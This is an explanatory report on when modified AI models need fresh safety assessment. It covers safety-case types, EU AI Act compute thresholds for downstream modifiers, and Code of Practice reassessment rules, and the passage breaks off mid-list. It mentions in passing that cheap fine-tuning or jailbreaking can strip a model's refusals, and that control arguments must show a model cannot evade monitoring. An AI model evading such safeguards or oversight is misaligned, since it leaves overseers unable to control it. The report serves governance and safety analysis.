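# When fine-tuned and modified AI models need a new safety assessment

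## What kinds of change to a model call its safety argument into question?

A safety argument, often called a safety case, is an evidence-based argument that a given AI model is acceptably safe for a given use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) took the idea from six British industries that already use it and worked out how AI developers could apply it. But an AI model seldom stays the same after it is assessed. Its developer continues to train it, other companies adapt it, and smaller models are derived from it.

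Suppose a company trains a language model, tests whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, concludes that it could not, and releases it in March. In June the company trains the model further to make it better at programming, and offers the new version under the old name. Meanwhile, a customer that makes hospital software trains a copy of the March version on clinical notes. The company has assessed only the March version. The June and clinical versions are both modified models. The company is the original developer of all three models, and the customer is a downstream modifier, meaning someone who changes a model but is neither its original developer nor acting for that developer.

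Strictly speaking, the March assessment covers only the March version. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to powerful models, makes a similar point about openly released models. It says that the developer evaluates one specific version, and that copies altered by other people go into use without any mechanism for evaluating them. But public repositories hold millions of models, a substantial share of them derived from a fairly small number of originals, and nobody is going to write a full safety argument for each. Someone therefore has to decide which changes matter, using triggers, which are conditions that oblige someone to assess or reassess a model's safety once they are met.

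### How developers make models, and how anyone can change them

A language model is a neural network with a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture. The architecture is the pattern of calculations that uses the weights to turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on a chosen set of examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model produce answers and adjusts the weights to make answers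 that score well more likely.

Fine-tuning generally means training an already trained model further, which changes its weights. Post-training and later modification are therefore technically much the same, though they happen at different times and are often done by different people. This similarity matters more than it used to because post-training has become a more important source of new capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger pre-training runs, but that since early 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

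Fine-tuning need not touch every weight. A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Other ways of changing or deriving a model are these:

- Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them.
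- Pruning deletes weights that contribute little.
- Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) count 48 techniques for adapting a trained model. They also complain that "fine-tuning" can mean updating all the weights, updating some of them, or training an add-on, and that the EU AI Act gives no technical definition of the term.

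Some changes do not alter the model's weights. A company can rewrite the standing instructions that precede every conversation, connect the model to a database or a web browser, or wrap it in software that lets it plan and act over many steps (scaffolding). It can also let the model reason for longer before answering, though training a model to reason well does change the weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating the model from the surrounding system by defining the model as the trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them. By this definition, a LoRA add-on is part of the model, while prompts, connected databases and the setting that controls randomness are not. Filters that screen inputs and outputs are harder to classify because some are simple rules and others are themselves trained.

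A product may be safe only because of its filter, which somebody who downloads only the weights does not get. Tools and scaffolding can also make a product far more capable without changing the model as defined here.

### Counting the training

Regulators needed some number for how much training a model has had, and they mostly settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives an approximation for large language models of the standard dense type, in which every weight takes part in processing every token (a token is a word or a piece of one):

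C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (in effect, the weights) and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per weight to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The European Commission (2025) gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, whose training compute is 6 × 3.8×10^9 × 3.3×10^12 ≈ 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

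Suppose a customer fine-tunes all the weights of that model on a large set of clinical notes, totalling 10 million tokens. P is the same in both calculations and cancels, so the fine-tuning uses 10 million divided by 3.3 trillion, or about three millionths, of the original compute. The customer would need over a trillion tokens to pass the EU's one-third criterion, above which a downstream modifier counts as the provider of a new model. Pruning and quantisation can be done without any training, in which case the formula gives zero.

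Convention partly determines which compute counts toward the EU's cumulative compute threshold for systemic risk. The Commission expects developers to include the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even for samples they discard. For a merged model, they must include the training of every model that went into it. In distillation, they may leave out the training of the teacher, so a small student of a very large teacher can have a modest figure however much of the teacher's ability it has learned. The Commission accepts estimates within an error margin of 30%.

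Raw compute also becomes a worse guide to capability over time, because better methods get more out of each operation. Effective compute tracks capability more closely because it adjusts training compute for better algorithms and data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines it as the raw compute that would have produced the same performance without the algorithmic innovations. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP today is equivalent to one of 6×10^24 FLOP using last year's methods. But the rate is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, so two careful developers could disagree by a factor of 20 about the effective compute of the same model after a single year.

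### What a safety argument rests on

To judge whether a model is dangerous, one has to look at the safety argument itself, because none of these figures measures that. Clymer and colleagues divide the arguments for safety into inability (the model cannot do the harm), control (safeguards around it stop it) and trustworthiness (it could do the harm but is not disposed to). They add a fourth, deference, in which people rely on the verdict of credible AI advisers, for systems much more powerful than the other three suit.

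In an inability argument, a red team playing the attacker lists the ways in which users or the model itself could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans either. The red team fine-tunes the model to do the tasks, and the model still fails. The argument assumes that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous strategies. It also requires that the model keep failing the tasks even as people modify it during the period of use.

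A control argument allows for a more capable model. It describes restrictions, such as monitoring or limited internet access, and gives evidence that neither users nor the model can get round them. A trustworthiness argument is that the model will keep behaving as intended because it did so when evaluators tested it in a wide variety of circumstances. A trained habit of refusing dangerous requests falls under trustworthiness because it is stored in the model's weights.

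Each kind of change bears on these supports differently.

| Change | The model cannot do the harm | Safeguards stop it | The model is not disposed to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive further training, including reinforcement learning | Weakened, since new skills are the aim | Weakened if the new skills help anyone evade the safeguards | Weakened, since training alters behaviour |
| Fine-tuning on a small dataset | Often holds, if the tests included fine-tuning | Holds if the modifier keeps the safeguards | Weakened, sometimes by harmless-looking data |
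| Distillation | Open: the student may gain abilities it lacked | The teacher's safeguards do not come with it | Open until someone tests the student |
| Merging | Weakened, since skills may combine | Holds if the modifier keeps the safeguards | Weakened |
| Pruning or quantisation | Usually holds | Weakened if the model now runs where nobody monitors it | Needs a check |
| Tools, scaffolding, longer reasoning | Weakened, with the weights unchanged | Weakened, since there are new ways to act | Weakened if the tests left such situations out |

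If the March argument rested on the model's inability to perform a dangerous skill, and the red team did its fine-tuning properly, then the argument probably also covers the clinical version. The red team tried to train that skill into the model and failed, and fine-tuning on clinical notes is less likely to add it, unless the notes contain knowledge that the red team's data lacked. The argument is less likely to cover the June version, the developer's own update, because more reinforcement learning on programming may add general problem-solving skill that the model lacked when it was tested in March.

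If the safety argument had relied on the model's refusals, it would also be in question for the clinical version. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite work in which fine-tuning on benign data unintentionally degraded a model's safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also reports a loss of safety after fine-tuning.

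*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety arguments will rely on a model's inability to cause serious harm, and that later ones will lose this option as models cross dangerous capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a law or a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Small changes to the weights affect arguments from inability less than other safety arguments. If the forecast is right, developers will have to replace them with arguments that a customer can undermine in an afternoon, so one assessment will cover fewer modified models over time.

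### The choices in any trigger

Whoever writes a trigger has to settle what to measure, against which baseline, and who then owes what.

Williams and colleagues want a measure that tracks risk, is easy to take, is hard to game and does not cover too many people. No single candidate does all of this. The compute spent on a modification is fairly easy to measure, but it misses fine-tuning that removes refusals with little compute, and a modifier can stay just under the threshold. Better scores on capability tests track some risks well, but nobody can know them until the modification is finished. A trigger could also depend directly on whether the conditions behind the original safety argument still hold, which is closest to the real concern but takes the most judgement. Some measures miss a whole stage of training. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*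 that pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model compresses text, does not depend on the later reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss would therefore not register the June update.

The baseline for measuring a change could be the previous version, the last fully assessed version, or the original model. If a developer always compares with the previous version, many small changes can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows. Some triggers use a fixed threshold instead of a baseline. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute has systemic risk, a category for the most capable models.

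The EU assigns its main duties to the provider, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A duty to reassess safety can be light or heavy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that downstream developers recheck safety after any fine-tuning, but accepts a spot-check of key scenarios as the minimum. Williams and colleagues would let some modifiers show only that their model stays within the bounds of the original developer's safety argument. They would also have original developers build in a margin for foreseeable changes.

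Neither the hospital-software company nor the original developer is well placed to do the whole safety assessment. The company has the clinical model but may know little about how the developer trained and tested the underlying model. The developer has that evidence but cannot predict every change its customers will make.

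## When does the EU treat a fine-tuned model as a new model with a new provider?

The EU decides this mainly by compute. If a downstream modifier uses more than a third as much compute as went into the original model, the European Commission will usually regard it as the provider of a new model. The hospital-software company from the earlier example uses far less than that because it fine-tunes on only a small set of clinical notes.

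The figure comes from Section 3.2 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the AI Act. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, general-purpose models may be modified or fine-tuned into new ones. But *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, points out that the Act does not settle who is then responsible for compliance. The guidelines give the Commission's answer to that question.

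### The test and the number that stands in for it

The Commission borrows from EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. By analogy, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third figure is an "indicative criterion" for such a change.

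It is unclear whether the threshold of one-third of the original compute, which the European Commission uses to decide when a modifier becomes a provider, has exceptions. The Commission uses a different compute figure, 10^23 FLOP, to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, and it states that a model above that figure may be too narrow to qualify, while a model below it may qualify because it is unusually versatile. Section 3.2, which covers modifiers, does not mention exceptions, but they could reasonably be inferred because the Commission says that every case needs its own assessment. On that reading, someone who made a model far more dangerous with very little compute would become its provider. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a compliance guide from artificialintelligenceact.eu, also gives the significant change itself as the trigger. In its FAQ, however, the Commission writes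 that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on the FAQ would conclude that it would not become a provider if it used less than that.

The guidelines do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, and it could adopt a different threshold or none. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that departs from them takes a risk.

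The criterion applies only to downstream modifiers, because the European Commission treats the original developer's later changes as part of the same model. The first step, before any calculation, is therefore to establish who made the change. This is usually easy with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. It is harder when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online interface and never holds the weights. The Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor in such cases, so the developer might count as the modifier.

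The modifier must also place the model on the EU market. That includes using it for internal processes essential to a service for other people, so the hospital-software company could not avoid the rule just by keeping the weights on its own servers.

### Why a third, and a third of what

The Commission gives a reason for each group of duties that a new provider takes on. It expects a modification this large to change the model enough that regulators and companies building on it need new documentation. The modification will probably also have used a lot of data, which matters for copyright. And if the original model has systemic risk, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk.

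Only the last reason is relevant to safety arguments. If the developer could not foresee the change, its own assessment does not cover the modified model. In practice, the rule also relies on the developer being able to foresee the effect of every smaller modification, which does not follow. The European Commission bases the one-third figure on an expectation and cites no measurements that favour it over a tenth or a half.

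The threshold is a fraction of the original compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. If a dense model with P parameters was originally trained on D tokens and is then trained on d more, the ratio of new to original compute is 6Pd ÷ 6PD = d ÷ D. The threshold is therefore a third of the original training tokens, whatever the model's size. The same holds for models that use only some of their weights for each token, as long as the share used stays the same.

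The annex includes an unnamed language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, using about 3.7×10^23 FLOP. To become the provider of a new model, a modifier would have to train it on more than 12 trillion further tokens, which would take about 1.2×10^23 FLOP. A somewhat larger model in the annex, with 2.5 billion parameters, was trained on 12 trillion tokens in total.

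For the 2.5-billion-parameter model, the threshold is 4 trillion tokens. A company that trained both models on 5 trillion tokens of new text would become the provider of the larger one but not the smaller one. The rule treats models equally regardless of their parameter count, as the Commission intended. But the more data the original developer used, the more a modifier can add before taking on a provider's obligations.

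The equation applies to training that adjusts every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and so skips roughly two of the six operations per weight and token. By this estimate, a company using LoRA would reach the threshold only after training on about half as many tokens as were used to train the original model.

An earlier version of the rule, proposed in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025), used fixed thresholds. A modifier would have taken on the ordinary duties at about 3×10^21 FLOP, and the heavier duties for a model with systemic risk at about 3×10^24. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two texts, describes the threshold as unchanged. The fraction is still a third, but it was a third of a fixed legal threshold in the draft and is a third of the original model's compute in the final version.

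The final rule sets a much higher threshold than the draft did. Under the draft, about 300 billion tokens would have been enough to meet the criterion for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a fortieth of what the final rule requires. For a model originally trained with 5×10^26 FLOP, the threshold rose from 3×10^24 FLOP in the draft to 1.7×10^26 in the final rule. Someone modifying that model can now use over 16 times the compute at which a new model is presumed to have systemic risk, and still not meet the criterion.

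In the draft, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly. In the final text, the Commission says that few modifications may meet the criterion now, and calls it "primarily forward-looking" because modifiers may use more compute in future. For now, the EU leaves nearly all fine-tuned models to whatever assessment the original developer made.

### When the modifier does not know the original compute

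Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission uses a legal threshold in its place. The cutoff for the compute used in the modification is then a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| Compute of the original model (FLOP) | Line if the modifier knows it | Line if the modifier cannot know or estimate it | The line falls by a factor of |
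|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7×10^23 | 1.2×10^23 | 3.3×10^22 | 3.7 |
| 9×10^24 | 3×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 | 90 |
| 2×10^25, with systemic risk | 6.7×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 | 2 |
| 5×10^26, with systemic risk | 1.7×10^26 | 3.3×10^24 | 50 |

If the modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold for becoming a new provider falls about fiftyfold for the largest model here, and by even more for a model just under 10^25 FLOP.

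In one of its examples, the Commission assumes that an H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 989 trillion operations per second at its peak and about half of that in practice. At the practical rate, 1,000 chips would need almost 11 years to reach 1.7×10^26 FLOP and about 11 weeks to reach 3.3×10^24. To reach the lowest figure in the table, 3.3×10^22 FLOP, 100 chips would need about eight days, which a medium-sized company could afford.

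The fallback is therefore the part of the rule most likely to affect anyone soon, and whether it applies depends largely on whether the original developer discloses how much compute it used. According to the FAQ, the European Commission expects developers to record compute in the documentation they keep for the authorities, but the FAQ does not list it among the things they must tell companies building on their models. Williams and colleagues had warned that rules for downstream developers may need a matching duty on the original developer to share documentation.

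A modifier that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model has a reason to estimate it, and to estimate high, because a higher figure raises the threshold at which the modifier becomes a provider. For an open-weight model, the modifier can count the parameters and needs only the number of training tokens. Training compute is then roughly six times the parameters multiplied by the tokens. For the most advanced models, this estimate will often be too low because it leaves out other compute that their developers must count. A low estimate also lowers the threshold, so the modifier would count as a provider too early rather than too late.

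### What counts as training compute

In the annex, the European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For a model with systemic risk, or to determine whether a model has it, it is the cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Most of the detailed counting rules apply to the cumulative figure.

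The choice of definition can matter more than the choice of fraction. Suppose a company modifies a model of 8 billion parameters by training it on one billion tokens written by a much stronger model of 400 billion parameters. It keeps only one answer in ten, as in an example that the Commission gives, so the stronger model has to write 10 billion tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per weight and token. The two parts of the work then come to:

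- Generating the data: 2 × 4×10^11 × 10^10 = 8×10^21 FLOP
- Training on it: 6 × 8×10^9 × 10^9 = 4.8×10^19 FLOP

If the smaller model has no systemic risk, only the compute used to train it counts. If it does have systemic risk, the company must also count the compute used to generate the data, including the nine in ten answers it threw away, which makes the total nearly 170 times larger. If the company had instead used a publicly accessible dataset of the same kind, the compute used to generate it would not count, because the Commission reasons that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data.

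The company does not count the training of the stronger model in either case. The annex also excludes compute for testing a model, and for experiments that only taught the developer's staff something, such as a more efficient way to train. Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning, does not count either. It is less clear whether to count the compute for the many answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning before each adjustment of its weights. For a model with systemic risk, this compute probably counts, either because it generated data or because it improved the model. For any other model, that depends on how narrowly one reads "directly contributing".

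The two definitions can give very different results for merged models. Averaging the weights of two models takes almost no computation, so under the narrow definition the modification is close to zero. Under the cumulative definition, the merged model's total includes the compute used to train both originals. If that rule also determines the size of the modification, merging one model into another trained with equal compute counts as a 100% modification. The Commission does not work through such a case.

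Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, and the one-third criterion compares two of them. If a modifier reports a ratio of exactly one third and the two errors lie in opposite directions, the true ratio could be anywhere from 18% to 62%, so it makes little sense to argue over whether a modification was 32% or 35%. The Commission allowed this margin because developers may have to estimate before training ends, and a tighter one would give a false impression of precision. Companies must document their assumptions and uncertainty, which limits how far they can exploit the margin.

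### What the new provider owes

For a model without systemic risk, the duties are light and cover only the modification. The modifier must document its changes for the authorities and companies that will build on the model, adopt a copyright policy for the data it used, and publish a summary of that data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

If the modifier releases the model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and no charge, it does not have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish the data summary. None of these obligations requires the modifier to test whether the model has become dangerous.

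The heavier duties apply when the original model already has systemic risk. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must give its compute figure and explain the calculation. The modifier must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply even if the model has an open-source licence.

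The modifier can contest the classification by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. An argument based on its safeguards will not succeed, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. The modifier's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

The EU's guidance does not entirely settle whether this assessment must cover the whole modified model. In the draft guidelines, the AI Office wrote that the modifier should do a new risk assessment, taking account of whatever it could learn about the original model. The final guidelines omit that sentence. In the FAQ, the European Commission describes the duties for significant modifications as limited to documenting the modification, which fits the ordinary duties but can hardly describe a risk assessment. The draft's reading is more workable, because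 a dangerous ability may come from the original training and the modification together, and it would be unclear what to test if the assessment covered only the modification.

Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but companies that modify those models may not get the same extra time. Before the final guidelines appeared, Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) suggested that extending the transition period to modified versions might be a solution for these companies. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), which discusses the final text, says the rules seem to apply to a third party that significantly changes an older model after 2 August 2025, though it expects questions about how this will work. If so, a modifier may have to assess a model with systemic risk before the original developer has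 to produce its own documentation.

### Modified models without a provider

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP, just below the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Another company then trains it further with 2×10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.1×10^25, which is over the threshold. But the modification used 22% of the original compute, so the second company does not meet the criterion for becoming a provider. The original developer is not responsible for the modified model either, because it neither made nor commissioned the change. As a result, there may be nobody who must assess the modified model's systemic risk, even though it is above the threshold.

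The AI Office's April draft had a rule for this case. If the original model had no systemic risk, and the modifier knew or could reasonably be expected to know how much compute was used to train it, the modifier would have had to add that figure to the compute used for the modification. If the total exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would have been presumed to be the provider of a model with systemic risk. The AI Office explained that without this rule nobody would have assessed that risk, because the original developer had no duty to. Section 3.2 of the final guidelines does not contain the rule.

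The gap is narrow. A modification falls into it only if it uses at most a third of the original model's training compute and still takes the total past 10^25 FLOP, which is possible only if the original model used between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If the original model used less, any modification large enough to pass the threshold also uses more than a third, so the modifier is a provider and the Act's presumption applies to its model.

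The Commission could also close the gap by interpretation. Its annex requires the cumulative figure to include the training of any weights that a model inherits, so the modified model's total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP by the Commission's own method. The Commission could then argue that a modification that takes a model over the Act's threshold significantly changes its systemic risk, whatever the fraction. This seems a good argument, but the company could cite the FAQ and point out that the Commission consulted on an explicit rule and did not keep it.

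The threshold may be harder to apply when a model is modified repeatedly. Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, each adding 30% to the compute of the version it received. If each company measures against that version, none becomes a provider, although the final model has about 2.2 times the compute of the first. If they all measure against the first model, the second company has added 39% and exceeds the threshold. The Commission refers only to the original model and does not explain which version that is after several modifications.

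All of these cases involve a great deal of training. Sun and colleagues object more generally to using compute as the measure, because a model's behaviour does not change in proportion to the compute used. Fine-tuning that uses little compute can defeat a model's safeguards, and they add that extensive updates to the weights may change its behaviour only slightly.

### Disputes about what was modified

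The European Commission's guidelines do not clearly define what a model is, according to Sun and colleagues, who cite Holtman and Chin's *An analysis of the GPAI model guidelines published by the European Commission* (July 2025). It is therefore unclear when somebody has modified a model, and whether certain modified models are unregulated.

Suppose a company takes an open-weight model, leaves its weights unchanged and adds a large filter it trained itself. If the filter is part of the model, the compute used to train it counts towards the one-third threshold. If the filter is part of the surrounding system, the company has not modified the model, even if the product behaves very differently.

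As a remedy, Sun and colleagues suggest that the Commission adopt their own definition of a model by updating the guidelines, which would not require amending the Act. Chin is a co-author, so their proposal develops the objection and is not an independent reply to it. In a white paper of May 2025, Chin and Holtman had proposed a simpler solution, under which each provider would state in its documentation exactly where its model ends. That would give modifiers a clear boundary, but it would also let the original developer influence which of its customers' changes count. Sun and colleagues accept that even a perfect definition of a model would not settle how large a modification has to be to count.

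Other proposals assess the size of the change directly. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025) proposes a hybrid legal test in which computation is only one element. As Sun and colleagues summarise it, the test would treat fine-tuning with minor adjustments as insubstantial, but reinforcement learning from human feedback and jailbreaking (changes that defeat a model's safeguards) as substantial. A modification that removes a model's refusals would therefore be substantial even if it used little computation. Sun and colleagues object that the test only shifts the dispute to what counts as a minor adjustment. A third group of researchers would compare how the model behaves before and after the change.

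According to Williams and colleagues, general criteria may fit a law's purpose better and need less updating, but they leave people less certain whether the law applies to them. The Commission chose certainty by using compute, which a modifier can roughly estimate in advance. That is a fair reason to use compute to decide who must file documents, but a much weaker reason to use it to decide whether anyone must check the model for danger.

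### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year after they took effect. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

According to Mätzler's December 2026 analysis, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026. Providers whose models have systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, infers that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked for themselves whether they meet the criteria and to have their documentation ready.

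The AI Omnibus amended the Act to ban AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that legislators also delayed the rules for high-risk systems until late 2027 or 2028, and that the AI Office is preparing separate guidelines on the "substantial modification" of such systems. A company whose clinical product is high-risk could have duties for that product even if its fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original model's training compute.

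A company that modifies a model and concludes that its changes fall below the threshold does not have to file anything as a provider. If it has miscounted, the AI Office will probably find out only by investigating or because someone reports it. The office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models.

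## What must the original developer reassess when its model is changed?

In the EU, an original developer that changes its own model never creates a new one, so no equivalent of the one-third criterion applies. The European Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of that model's "lifecycle". If the model has systemic risk, the developer must assess and reduce that risk throughout the lifecycle. In the earlier example, the June version, which the company had trained further on programming, is legally the same model as the March version. If that model has systemic risk, the company's duty to assess it continued without a break.

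### One model from pre-training onwards

The lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which the European Commission defines as the foundational run that uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Any later development by the developer or on its behalf belongs to the same model, whether it happens before or after release. The Commission reads the word "model" broadly because developers distil, quantise and merge models in a repeated, interlinked process, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

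On this reading, products that a developer makes from the same pre-training run are one model even if their names differ, and a newly pre-trained replacement is a new model even if it keeps the old name. Distilled models are harder to classify. A student that the developer pre-trained separately would seem to have its own lifecycle, but the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make the boundary between models less clear.

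The developer must keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle and apply its copyright policy to new training data. For systemic risk, the Commission expects the developer to take ongoing measures, as well as more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. It does not specify how large a change must be to require the more thorough measures.

If its model starts below 10^25 FLOP, the developer must also monitor the total training compute as it continues training, and notify the Commission if the total reaches or will reach that threshold. Because all the training counts as its own, the original developer cannot take the model past the threshold without having to assess its systemic risk, whereas an outsider may be able to do so without anyone having to assess it.

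### Why the EU treats outsiders differently

The Commission's safety reason for the one-third criterion is that the original developer cannot foresee the effects of so large a change. This reason does not apply when the developer changes its own model, because it chooses the training data, holds the earlier test results and can test the new version before release. A threshold would also be less useful here, because the developer is clearly responsible for its own update and the only open question is how much it must reassess.

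The danger of a change does not depend on who made it. Suppose a developer and one of its customers fine-tune copies of the same model on the same small dataset, with the same results. The developer may have to redo its risk assessment, while the customer has no obligations as a provider, even if the customer's version reaches just as many people.

Williams and colleagues warn that if rules restrict only the original developer, it could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it is not allowed to do itself. The Commission has partly prevented this by also counting work done on the developer's behalf. Williams and colleagues suggest a more general remedy, holding responsible whoever has ultimate economic authority over the development.

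The lifecycle rule may also give developers more time than outsiders. Models released before August 2025 still have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), which covers the July 2026 amendments. If an update is legally the same model as its predecessor, a 2026 version of an older model seems to get the extra time too, even if it is much better. A developer that relied on this for a major upgrade would be taking a risk, but the rule sets no limit on how much a model can change and still count as the same model.

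### When a developer must update its report

The most detailed procedure for reassessment is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). The Commission's guidelines do not give one. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A single model can have many versions, including some with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards.

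Before release, a developer that has signed must carry out a full assessment. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, partly by testing the model, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It then gives the AI Office a Model Report containing a detailed justification for accepting the risks. The report must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, so the developer specifies in advance some of the changes that would require a reassessment.

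The procedure after that is as follows:

1. The developer runs lighter evaluations at points it has chosen and justified beforehand. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, the computation used to produce answers, or the tools available to the model. The evaluations can be automated and need not meet the standards for a full assessment.
2. It also monitors the model in use and keeps track of serious incidents. Depending on what it finds, it tests more widely or deeply, or repeats the full assessment.
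3. It must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification.
4. Each update requires a full assessment, although the developer can reuse any parts of the previous one that are still appropriate.
5. It gives the AI Office the updated report, with a log of the changes, within five business days of approving it. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report first and take up to 15 business days longer over the full one.

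The *Code of Practice* gives several examples of grounds for an update, some of which can require a developer to reassess a model even if its weights have not changed. One of the listed conditions may have been met. Further post-training, new tools or more computation at the time of use may have materially changed the model's abilities or tendencies. People may be using the model in materially different ways, or a serious incident or near miss may have involved it or a similar model. Better test methods may also suggest that the original assessment was wrong.

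The deadline depends on whether the developer's own deliberate change made the reassessment necessary. If the developer learns of an incident or a new test method, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to update the report. If its own deliberate change undermines the justification, it must finish the full assessment and the updated report before it puts the changed version on the market.

Suppose the March argument relied on the model being unable to carry out a long attack on a computer network. The June training was meant to make the model better at long programming tasks, so the company would probably have to complete a full assessment before releasing the retrained model. If the company had only made the model's answers shorter, a lighter evaluation would probably be enough.

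Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate minimum for most model evaluations, so a company that releases a new version every month could hardly complete a full set for each one. Much therefore depends on how "materially" is interpreted, and the Code sets no numerical threshold for it. The developer makes the first judgement and has a commercial interest in finding that its changes are minor. Some companies have published their own criteria, but those are voluntary too.

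The wording has one advantage over a rule that compares each version with the last. A developer must ask whether its justification still holds, so small updates count if together they undermine it.

A developer must also provide an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the developer has identified. The six-month rule limits how long a gradual change can go unassessed, but it does not cover a developer's older or smaller models.

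### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Developers can do less safety assessment for a model that closely resembles one they already have good reason to consider safe. They decide this separately for each systemic risk. The *Code of Practice* names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer may have to consider other risks too.

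It first needs a safe reference model. To qualify, a model must meet all three of these conditions for the risk in question:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its report.
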